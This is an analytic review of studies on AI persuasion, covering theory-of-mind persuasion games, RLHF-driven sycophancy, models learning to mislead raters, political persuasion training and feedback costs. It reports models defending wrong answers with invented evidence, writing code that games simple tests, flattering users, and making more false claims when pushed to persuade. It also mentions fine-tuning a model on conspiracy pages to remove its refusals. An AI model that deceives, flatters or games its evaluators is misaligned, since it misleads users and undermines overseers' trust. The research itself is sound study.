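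Predicting a reaction is easier than planning to cause one. In a classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. A model can answer correctly from the pattern that people look for things where they last saw them. A persuader has to choose what to say, and may first have to find out what the listener knows.

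*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes associative from causal theory of mind. Associative theory of mind links cues to likely behavior. A persuader might notice, for instance, that drivers who complain about buses often respond well to traffic figures. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behavior. A persuader who has it can work out why this driver opposes the charge and which belief the decision depends on, then choose a fact that would change that belief. Moore and colleagues call this use of causal theory of mind "planning theory of mind".

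One experiment used a game in which a persuader tries to influence a target's choice among three policy proposals. In one version, each proposal affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know four of the effects and starts out preferring C. Two particular facts would move the target to A, but the full set would move it to B, so the persuader must choose which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

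In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask about these things or infer them from the conversation.

The target in the first experiment was a bot with fixed values that made only rational inferences. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only facts about the proposals could change its choice. Of the nine facts, two were necessary, two would spoil the result and five made no difference. A persuader who reveals a random fact n times, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

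(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is 6.

The researchers compared OpenAI's o3 with 124 people recruited online. In two further experiments, with 152 and 79 participants, they replaced the bot with human targets. Targets in the first of these followed values the researchers assigned and could earn a bonus for choosing well, while those in the second used their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

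| Target | Knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% of about 200 games | 29% of 202 |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% of about 200 | 22% of 199 |
| Person, assigned values | Hidden | 51% of 43 | 34% of 44 |
| Person, assigned values | Revealed | 66% of 35 | 35% of 62 |
| Person, own values | Hidden | 43% of 23 | 37% of 57 |
| Person, own values | Revealed | 94% of 18 | 54% of 48 |

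o3 did no better than chance against the bot with hidden values. In one published conversation, it opened by saying that proposal A would speed up the development of language models and increase public trust in them. Both effects were bad according to the bot's assigned values, but o3 didn't ask about those values until its fourth message. On average, o3 revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions in these games, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1.

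The same approach worked much better on human targets. When people were assigned values that o3 couldn't see, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and revealed 4.4 facts, yet still won about half the time. People volunteered information that the bot would not have shared. They could also side with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the bot always kept its earlier choice.

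To see how much the listener mattered, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. o3 would have won 2% of them instead of 51%, and human persuaders 2% instead of 34%. So human persuaders, like o3, succeeded mostly in ways that would have failed with the bot. Even so, the targets' choices almost never served their assigned values worse than the bot's would have.

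The evidence that o3 persuades people better than other people do is weaker. Its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. In the hidden games from both experiments combined, o3 succeeded about 48% of the time and people about 36%, a difference that could still be chance. The researchers also excluded 406 of the 835 games with human targets because the target's first choice didn't fit that target's values. The 94% in the last row comes from 17 wins in 18 games.

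It is also unclear why o3 failed with the bot. Moore and colleagues favor the explanation that it has only associative theory of mind, but they note that limits on planning or memory, or the strangeness of a partner who never helps, could produce the same result. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, on an earlier version of the game. With the normal instructions, the model won about 20% of hidden games. It won 60% after reading an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose at every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. Each of these variants had only 20 games, but the results suggest that o1-preview had a narrower problem, since it could use the answers fairly well once something had prompted it to ask.

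### Changing beliefs without talking

Newer models are better at planning how to make someone believe something, at least when nothing important is hidden from the model. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) gave models goals such as making Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model could move people and objects but couldn't tell anyone anything. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she is away.

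For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved, and asked the model where everything was and what each character believed. This tests whether the model understands a situation separately from whether it can bring that situation about. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly.

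| | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Three of the models could usually say what the characters believed but failed most of the time to create those beliefs, as one would expect if predicting minds and planning around them were separate skills. GPT-5 had no such gap. When it had to act, it succeeded on 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, so its answers were a poor guide to what it could do. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks presented as a series of actions.

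Models have clearly improved between generations, since two Claude Haiku models from 2024 almost never succeeded by acting. Release date can't fully explain the differences, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out a few weeks after GPT-5 and did much worse. The human comparison is also modest, as the 40 participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks. Their success varied less between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than GPT-5's did.

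GPT-5's result is consistent with o3's failure with the bot. The characters in this experiment went wherever the model sent them and believed exactly what they had seen. The model didn't need to discover anyone's values or previous knowledge, which makes the task more like the revealed condition, where o3 also did well. Success also fell as tasks combined more goals, and GPT-5 passed between 60% and 70% of the larger ones.

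### Winning a debate without following it

A model may be able to persuade people without a good grasp of the argument. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) report that models swayed both opponents and audiences in informal debates, but couldn't reliably judge the quality of an argument or determine whether it had supporting reasons.

The first version of the study, by de Wynter and Yuan (2025), describes 51 debates. Most were between a person and GPT-4 Turbo, which followed a set of debating rules and noted its opponent's apparent position and strategy before each reply. Only 7% of the human debaters said they had changed their minds. People who heard the debates as audio were easier to sway. Those who didn't know AI was involved reported a change of position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew or had been warned,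 although each group had only five people.

Five professional annotators then marked each argument on questions such as whether it gave reasons and whether those reasons were relevant. Their agreement with each other was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four language models did the same task, and their agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The models often marked an argument as giving no reasons when people could see some. They were also inconsistent, since the side a model named as the winner was the one it had given higher argument scores in only 55% of cases, compared with 73% for people.

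This evidence that a model can persuade without understanding is weaker than it looks. The researchers used different models for debating and judging, to avoid favoritism, so no single model both won the debates and misjudged them. Marking arguments against a list of criteria is also an unusual task, and a debater can answer an objection well without being able to classify it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion, that models could partly recover how the arguments in a debate fit together, but their success depended heavily on the debate's length, the order of the arguments and the model's size. All of these models are now old, though METR also found recent ones worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

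### From prediction to planning

Models probably persuade easily in part because they can predict how readers will react. A model that has read millions of arguments can anticipate the usual objection to a policy and answer it in the same message, before the reader raises it, by imitating writers who had already thought about their readers. But o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing, and in the persuasion experiments models succeeded largely by supplying a lot of information. Neither requires knowing much about the particular reader. The ability to predict readers may therefore matter less for persuasion than the argument from pretraining implies.

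Predicting responses matters even less for long tasks, because a prediction doesn't choose an action. Suppose a model can predict perfectly how the driver would respond to any message. Finding the best of ten possible messages still requires comparing ten predictions. Planning six messages ahead, with ten options each time, gives 10⁶ sequences to compare, even if each message has only one possible reply. Predicting the next token doesn't train a model to carry out this search or find a shortcut through it.

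Pretraining also gives no special credit for useful questions. Suppose a forum user asks the driver which bus route is too slow, and the answer settles the argument. The model's penalty on the question depends only on the probability it gave those words. The answer appears in the training text even if the model fails to predict the question, so, unlike an agent in the middle of a task, the model never loses information by failing to ask.

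Training a model to act can make it worse at predicting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with RLHF predicted ordinary text less well than the base models they came from, and that retraining them on prediction didn't fully close the gap. This suggests a trade-off between predicting and acting, though it doesn't show that every kind of agent training has this effect.

Human listeners make up for much of a speaker's missing planning. They say what is bothering them, ask about what they don't understand and overlook points that don't apply to them. A computer system is more like the rational bot. It returns little beyond what an agent requests, so an agent that changes a payroll program without checking who depends on it may not discover the mistake until the wrong people have been paid.

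## Does training on human approval make a model more persuasive?

In preference optimization, unlike in pretraining, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to write more of the kind people choose. If people tend to choose answers that sound convincing, this stage could teach the model to be persuasive without anyone intending it.

### How choices become a reward

A reward model turns the gap between two answers' scores into a probability, P, that a rater will prefer one to the other. The formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952.

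Developers adjust the reward model to lower the average, over all pairs, of

−ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

This is the same penalty used in pretraining, applied to a choice between two answers instead of to a token. With enough data, the difference between the two answers' scores approaches the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer one answer in three out of four comparisons, its score ends up higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

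The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers. If they maximized the score alone, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training maximizes

average score − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ original model)

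KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. A larger β weakens the penalty and so pushes the model harder toward high scores. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × score)

In this ideal case, training only makes the original model's answers more or less common. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, generate N answers, and send the one the reward model scores highest. This method, best-of-N sampling, tends to favor the same answers that training would.

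### A wrong answer that wins

Suppose a user asks what a £200 coat costs after a 20% discount and then a further 10% off. Sometimes the model gives the correct answer, £144, in one terse line. At other times it adds the discounts together and gives the wrong answer, £140, with a friendly, well-organized explanation.

Raters who are in a hurry notice the mistake 30% of the time, and then they always choose the correct answer. Otherwise they judge by style, and choose the wrong answer 80% of the time. The wrong answer therefore wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons, and its score ends up ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 higher. If the original model gave the wrong answer 40% of the time and β is 5, the new odds of a wrong answer are

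(0.40/0.60) × e^(5 × 0.24) ≈ 2.2

so the trained model is wrong 69% of the time.

If raters noticed the mistake 60% of the time, the wrong answer would win only 32% of comparisons, and the same training would reduce it from 40% of the model's answers to under 2%. Training makes the wrong answer rarer only if raters notice the mistake more than 37.5% of the time, because at that rate the wrong answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. Training on approval can therefore make a model more or less accurate, depending on how often raters catch mistakes. The effect also depends on how often the original model made the mistake. If it had done so only 1% of the time, training with the careless raters would have raised the rate to only 3%.

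In this example, the model gets better at convincing raters that an answer is good. That is different from agreeing with users or changing their minds. Approval training might encourage all three, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined human choices that Anthropic had collected for training and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing for these preferences sometimes made answers less truthful, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

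Shapira and colleagues looked for the same bias in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken guess, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made a model agree with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the rest, as the mathematics predicts.

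One possible reason is that some raters share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as a chatbot's users do. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

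People like an agreeable assistant, but it may not change their opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used instructions instead of training to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were agreeable to different degrees. When a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

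Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But the four versions didn't differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a sizable difference, and none of the versions had instructions to persuade anyone.

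Agreement can still push people further in the direction they already lean. Naveed and Fain cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, each with about 800 people, on the kind of personal conflict in which most outsiders would think the participant was wrong. Participants who read a sycophantic AI response or talked with a sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right than those who got a franker response. This is a real change of attitude, but a campaign trying to win over its opponents needs to move them away from the views they already hold.

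### Convincing the rater

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether approval training makes wrong answers more convincing, using small models with about 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote programs, and computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to check each program.

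After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. When the model was wrong about a passage, the share of readers who believed it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. In the programming task, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. It learned to write less readable programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

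This result became well known, but the training was flawed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The model in training saw only a short opening extract, too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The training could therefore make its answers more convincing but not more accurate.

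Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. But they reran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. A second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many developers also cut long inputs short and that real raters often have no time to check a long reference text.

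Both results fit the example of the coat. A reward model without the passage can't catch mistakes, so a plausible wrong answer scores as well as a correct one. When training has access to the facts, the correct answer usually has an advantage. Wen and colleagues therefore showed what approval training can do when checking fails almost completely, and their figures are a poor guide to its effect on a typical assistant. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong this incentive is in practice.

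*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading uses of true facts all became more frequent in a test called Marketplace. Like the work by Wen and colleagues, the study covers how people or automated judges rate answers. It did not measure attitudes, so it can't show whether training makes a model better at changing them.

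### Training a model to change minds

The largest study to do so is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a stance on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns. The researchers measured persuasion much as the later experiments with debaters did.

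The researchers used conversations from the first experiment to make models more persuasive. They fine-tuned two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Separately, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would move. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most.

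This is best-of-N sampling with scores that predict a change of opinion instead of the approval that RLHF rewards. It doesn't change the persuading model's weights. The table compares it with the other changes the study tested.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open Llama models | 0.3, not significant |
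| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Instruction to supply information instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The reward model raised the Llama models' persuasive effect by about a third, from a baseline of 7.3 points. The smaller model improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study's headline figure, that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, probably comes from this improvement.

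Commercial models started from a higher baseline of 9.8 points and gained much less. The researchers suggest this is because these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose between. This explanation fits the mathematics, since selection has little effect when the candidates are nearly the same.

Instructing models to supply information raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27%. No method of personalization added more than a point. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also used details such as age and party in training.

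Pretraining compute had a steady but modest influence. Across all the models, each tenfold increase went with 1.6 more points, and among open models with identical post-training the figure was 1.8. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the trend was too weak to detect. The two versions of GPT-4o show why, since they probably had the same pretraining and still differed by 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, matching that difference through pretraining alone would take

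10^(3.5/1.6) ≈ 150 times as much compute

The persuasion training used the opinions people gave just after a conversation as its reward, the kind of feedback that worried Barnes. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. But that experiment came before the persuasion training, so nobody knows whether the extra effect from the reward model lasted as well.

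### The loss of accuracy

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell in most cases where persuasion rose. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models. The share was 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

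Hackenburg and colleagues also used machine learning to identify the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, personalization and training. These combinations had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

False claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts when it has to supply many. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made claims 4.9 points more accurate but did not make the model detectably more persuasive.

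The number of claims explains only part of what the reward model did. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. When the researchers compared instructions, each extra claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

of the 2.3-point gain. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the reward model mostly selected replies for other qualities, perhaps including how well a fact answered what the person had just written.

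### A smaller study with the opposite pattern

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported nearly the reverse in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026). Their 835 American participants read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and spent at least 45 seconds on each text. They rated their agreement just before and just after each one. One group read neutral texts, and the others read texts that a model had tailored to their age, politics and values.

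The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they first fine-tuned it on web pages that promoted conspiracy theories, which stopped the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion experiment.

Finally, they applied identity preference optimization (IPO), which needs no separate reward model. Each training example was a pair of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved its reader more. IPO measures how much more likely the model has become to write each argument, and pushes the difference between the two, on a logarithmic scale, toward a fixed target. The penalty for each pair is

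(ln[new probability of winner / old probability] − ln[new probability of loser / old probability] − 1/(2τ))²

where a larger τ gives a smaller target and keeps the model closer to its starting point.

| Text | Participants | Average change of attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 156 | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 |
| Plus fine-tuning on arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| Plus IPO | 176 | 0.185 |
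| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments had a clear benefit, with group averages differing by 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). IPO added almost nothing (d = 0.03), and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text.

The two studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A conversation | Ten short texts |
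| Starting model | Llama, fine-tuned on ordinary conversations | Llama, fine-tuned on conspiracy pages |
| Persuasive examples | Successful conversations | Written arguments |
| Preference method | Reward model picks the best of 12 or more replies | IPO changes the model's weights |
| Gain from fine-tuning | Too small to detect | d = 0.30 |
| Gain from preference method | 2.3 points | Too small to detect |

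The starting models may explain why fine-tuning helped in only one study. In the *Science* study, the Llama models could already hold a conversation and follow an instruction to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained theirs to write a conspiracy page when given its title, so practice with ordinary arguments may have restored a basic ability to argue for a claim.

An earlier experiment makes this more plausible. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed 25,982 Americans a message written by one of 24 models, a message written by a person, or no message. They checked whether each message was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that often failed these checks persuaded nobody, and larger models had no clear advantage once the researchers adjusted for the results of the checks. So fine-tuning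 may help a great deal when a model struggles to write a relevant argument, but very little once it can.

The disagreement about preference methods may not be real. The averages and standard deviations that Dalmiere and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 for the gain from IPO. The gain from fine-tuning was 0.076, so IPO could have added more than three-quarters as much again without the experiment detecting it. In the *Science* study, the reward model increased the effect by about a third. The same proportional gain here would be about

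(0.178 − 0.056) × 0.32 ≈ 0.04

which is well inside the interval.

IPO also had little new information to learn from, because its pairs came from the same arguments as the fine-tuning. The preferred argument in each pair was the one with the larger change in rating, which may partly reflect who happened to read it. The reward model had 56,283 conversations, over which such chance differences tend to average out, and it could take into account what each person had just written.

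The result for GPT-4 is harder to accept. In the *Science* study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and GPT-4 Turbo was among the more persuasive models in the 2024 experiment. In a supplementary analysis by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 also did better than the neutral text whether people's initial agreement was low, medium or high, which is hard to reconcile with the two averages being nearly identical. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, so it is better evidence that fine-tuning can help a weak persuader than that preference optimization or GPT-4 is ineffective.

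### Ordinary assistant training

These experiments show that developers can make a model more persuasive by training or selecting for persuasion. There is little evidence on whether ordinary assistant training does so as a side effect.

The most direct comparison comes from a pilot for the 2024 experiment, which had 2,325 participants. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the base model Llama 2 7B, each on 10,000 example answers to ordinary requests. They compared these copies with Meta's assistant version of the model, which had far more post-training, including RLHF. The four models were about equally persuasive.

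This is some evidence against a large effect of approval training. But each model supplied only 30 messages, so the pilot could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. The example answers also came largely from OpenAI models that had been through RLHF, so a model that imitates them may pick up some of the effects of that training.

However, ordinary post-training can affect persuasiveness a good deal. The newer of the two versions of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive, though OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make it better at political persuasion. But OpenAI hasn't published enough about the changes to show whether they involved human approval, new example answers or something else, such as a tendency to include more facts.

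Assistants also use persuasive techniques without instructions to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), five models gave advice and information to simulated users, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labeled the techniques in all the replies. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular Reddit comments on the same topics. The models' most common technique was an appeal to logic. But the list of 40 techniques includes encouragement and logical argument, so it would be hard to write a helpful reply without using any. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's attitude changed, or test the models before their approval training.

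A better experiment would start with two copies of the same fine-tuned model. One would get preference optimization on everyday approval ratings, and the other would get an equal amount of further training on example answers. Both would then try to change people's minds under the same instructions. If the approval-trained copy was more persuasive, researchers could limit both copies to the same number of claims to see whether raters had rewarded better arguments or just more information.

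Until someone runs that experiment, the *Science* study gives the best indication of how much persuasive skill approval training could explain. Its Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, without any preference optimization of their own. A reward model built specifically for persuasion added another 2.3 points. The models therefore had most of their persuasive skill before the reward model was added, so human approval is unlikely to be its main source.

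## Why is a persuasive message cheaper to grade than a long task?

People can rate their own opinion in a few seconds right after a conversation, but an expert may need hours to check whether an agent did a week of work properly. According to the argument from feedback, models should therefore get good at persuasion first, because developers can collect far more feedback on it.

### Thirty million conversations

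In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes estimated how much feedback a determined developer could buy. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 5 million hours of people's time. That is enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending with the person reporting their opinion.

A price for expert work comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of labor. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, so the same budget would fund

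$100,000,000 / $2,400 ≈ 42,000 tasks

The same budget covers 720 times as many conversations as tasks, because each task takes 96 times as long and the hourly wage is 7.5 times as high.

A developer that needs examples to imitate or a human baseline has to pay people to do the task. Even METR economizes on this. In the January revision of its time horizons, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

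Grading work usually takes less time than doing it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models and others on real work from 44 occupations, such as slide decks and spreadsheets. Professionals took seven hours on average to do a task, while experts took a little over an hour to compare the finished products. Judging how an agent did the work takes longer than judging the result. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step that agents took on 305 computer tasks, and annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours labeling each task.

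The table shows what $100 million would buy, assuming $150 an hour for experts and $20 for everyone else.

| Purchase | Hours each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute conversation with a rating | 1/6 | 30 million |
| Expert comparison of finished work | 1 | 670,000 |
| Labels for every step of one agent trace | 5 to 20 | 250,000 to 1 million |
| Expert doing a 16-hour task | 16 | 42,000 |

For grading alone, persuasion is roughly 30 to 120 times cheaper, so even developers with small budgets can afford persuasion training. The reward model in the *Science* study learned from 56,283 conversations. At nine minutes each and Barnes's wage, those conversations would cost about $170,000, as much as about 70 of the 16-hour tasks.

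### One reward for hundreds of actions

Even a perfectly accurate grade at the end of a long task doesn't show which actions earned it. Researchers call working this out credit assignment. Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on a policy gradient. After an attempt with n actions, training changes the model's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × [∇ln p(a₁) + ∇ln p(a₂) + … + ∇ln p(aₙ)]

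R is the reward at the end. b is the baseline, typically the average reward over several attempts at the same task. p(a₁) is the probability the model gave to its first action, and ∇ln p(a₁) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest.

The same factor, R − b, multiplies every term. Suppose an agent succeeds in one attempt out of four, so b is 0.25. Every action in the successful attempt gets a factor of +0.75, and every action in the failed attempts gets −0.25. In the earlier example of the faulty sales report, the attempt succeeded despite a wrong guess about time zones, so this formula would reinforce that guess with the same factor as the step that found the fault.

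Such mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, because helpful actions occur more often in successes than in failures. But the number of attempts this takes rises quickly with the length of the task. Imagine a task with n choices, each good or bad, in which the chance of success equals the share of good choices. Changing one choice then changes the chance of success by 1/n. If about half of all attempts succeed, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires roughly

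2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (1/n)² ≈ 4n²

attempts with each option. For a conversation with six replies, that is about 140 attempts. For a task with 200 actions, it is about 160,000.

Training doesn't have to evaluate every choice to this standard, and in real tasks a few decisions often matter much more than the rest, which makes them easier to identify. Still, the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes the same tendency in practice, with a single final reward becoming sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

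A developer training a model to persuade can also ask listeners for ratings more often. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement after each message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, about half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partway back. A developer could use such ratings to reward individual messages. Each rating takes only seconds, although asking repeatedly may affect the answers. The labels that Wang and colleagues collected for agents' steps took more than four minutes each.

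Without such labels, an agent that fails at the first of nine subgoals gets the same zero as one that fails at the last. Several teams have tried to divide up the credit without paying people to do it:

- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes a popular method, GRPO, for using one baseline throughout an attempt, even though the agent's prospects change as it works. It instead uses what happened later in an attempt to revise the estimated value of each step.
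- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps. The mixture at each step depends on how unlikely the model considered its own response.
- In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent writes summaries of its work as it goes and cites the turns that mattered. Training then compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts, and gives extra credit to some of them.

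On tasks such as online shopping and web research, the last two methods outperformed the alternatives their developers tested. So credit assignment makes agents more expensive to train, but it hasn't stopped developers from training them.

### What a listener's answer is worth

Persuasion is easy to grade partly because the goal is modest. If the goal is to change what a listener reports a few minutes later, the listener's answer is the result itself. A reviewer's opinion of a week of programming is only evidence about whether the program works, and good evidence takes time to gather. A reviewer could score the program after a minute's glance, but that score would be much weaker evidence. The argument from feedback therefore compares a superficial goal for persuasion with a demanding one for long tasks.

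Persuasion also becomes slow to grade when the goal is a lasting change in people's opinions. Most of the effect fades within months, so a rating right after the conversation is a poor training reward for that goal. A developer could survey people again later, but if every round of training had to wait a month for the results, 100 rounds would take more than eight years. Training on a single large batch of delayed ratings would be faster, but the model couldn't learn from people's responses to its newer attempts.

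Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to action. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second petition experiment, a strategy's effect on opinions again had no clear relation to its effect on signing (a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies). In the first, how much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their opinions (0.87 across conditions) but not with whether they signed (−0.15). A model rewarded for changing opinions might therefore get no better at collecting signatures.

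However, a developer who wants signatures can reward signatures. The conversations averaged seven minutes, and a website recorded who signed, so this feedback takes about as little effort to collect as a rating. This works because signing a petition is a small action people can take immediately. Confirming that somebody voted differently, or kept up a monthly donation for a year, would take as long as judging many research projects.

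### When a program does the checking

No program can determine whether a person has changed their mind, so each new rating takes somebody's time, and a listener can't unhear an argument. A developer can reset a software task as often as necessary, and once its tests exist, grading another attempt takes almost no effort.

The main expense is building the task. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, though complex software tasks can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. A practice copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. One copy can be used for hundreds of tasks.

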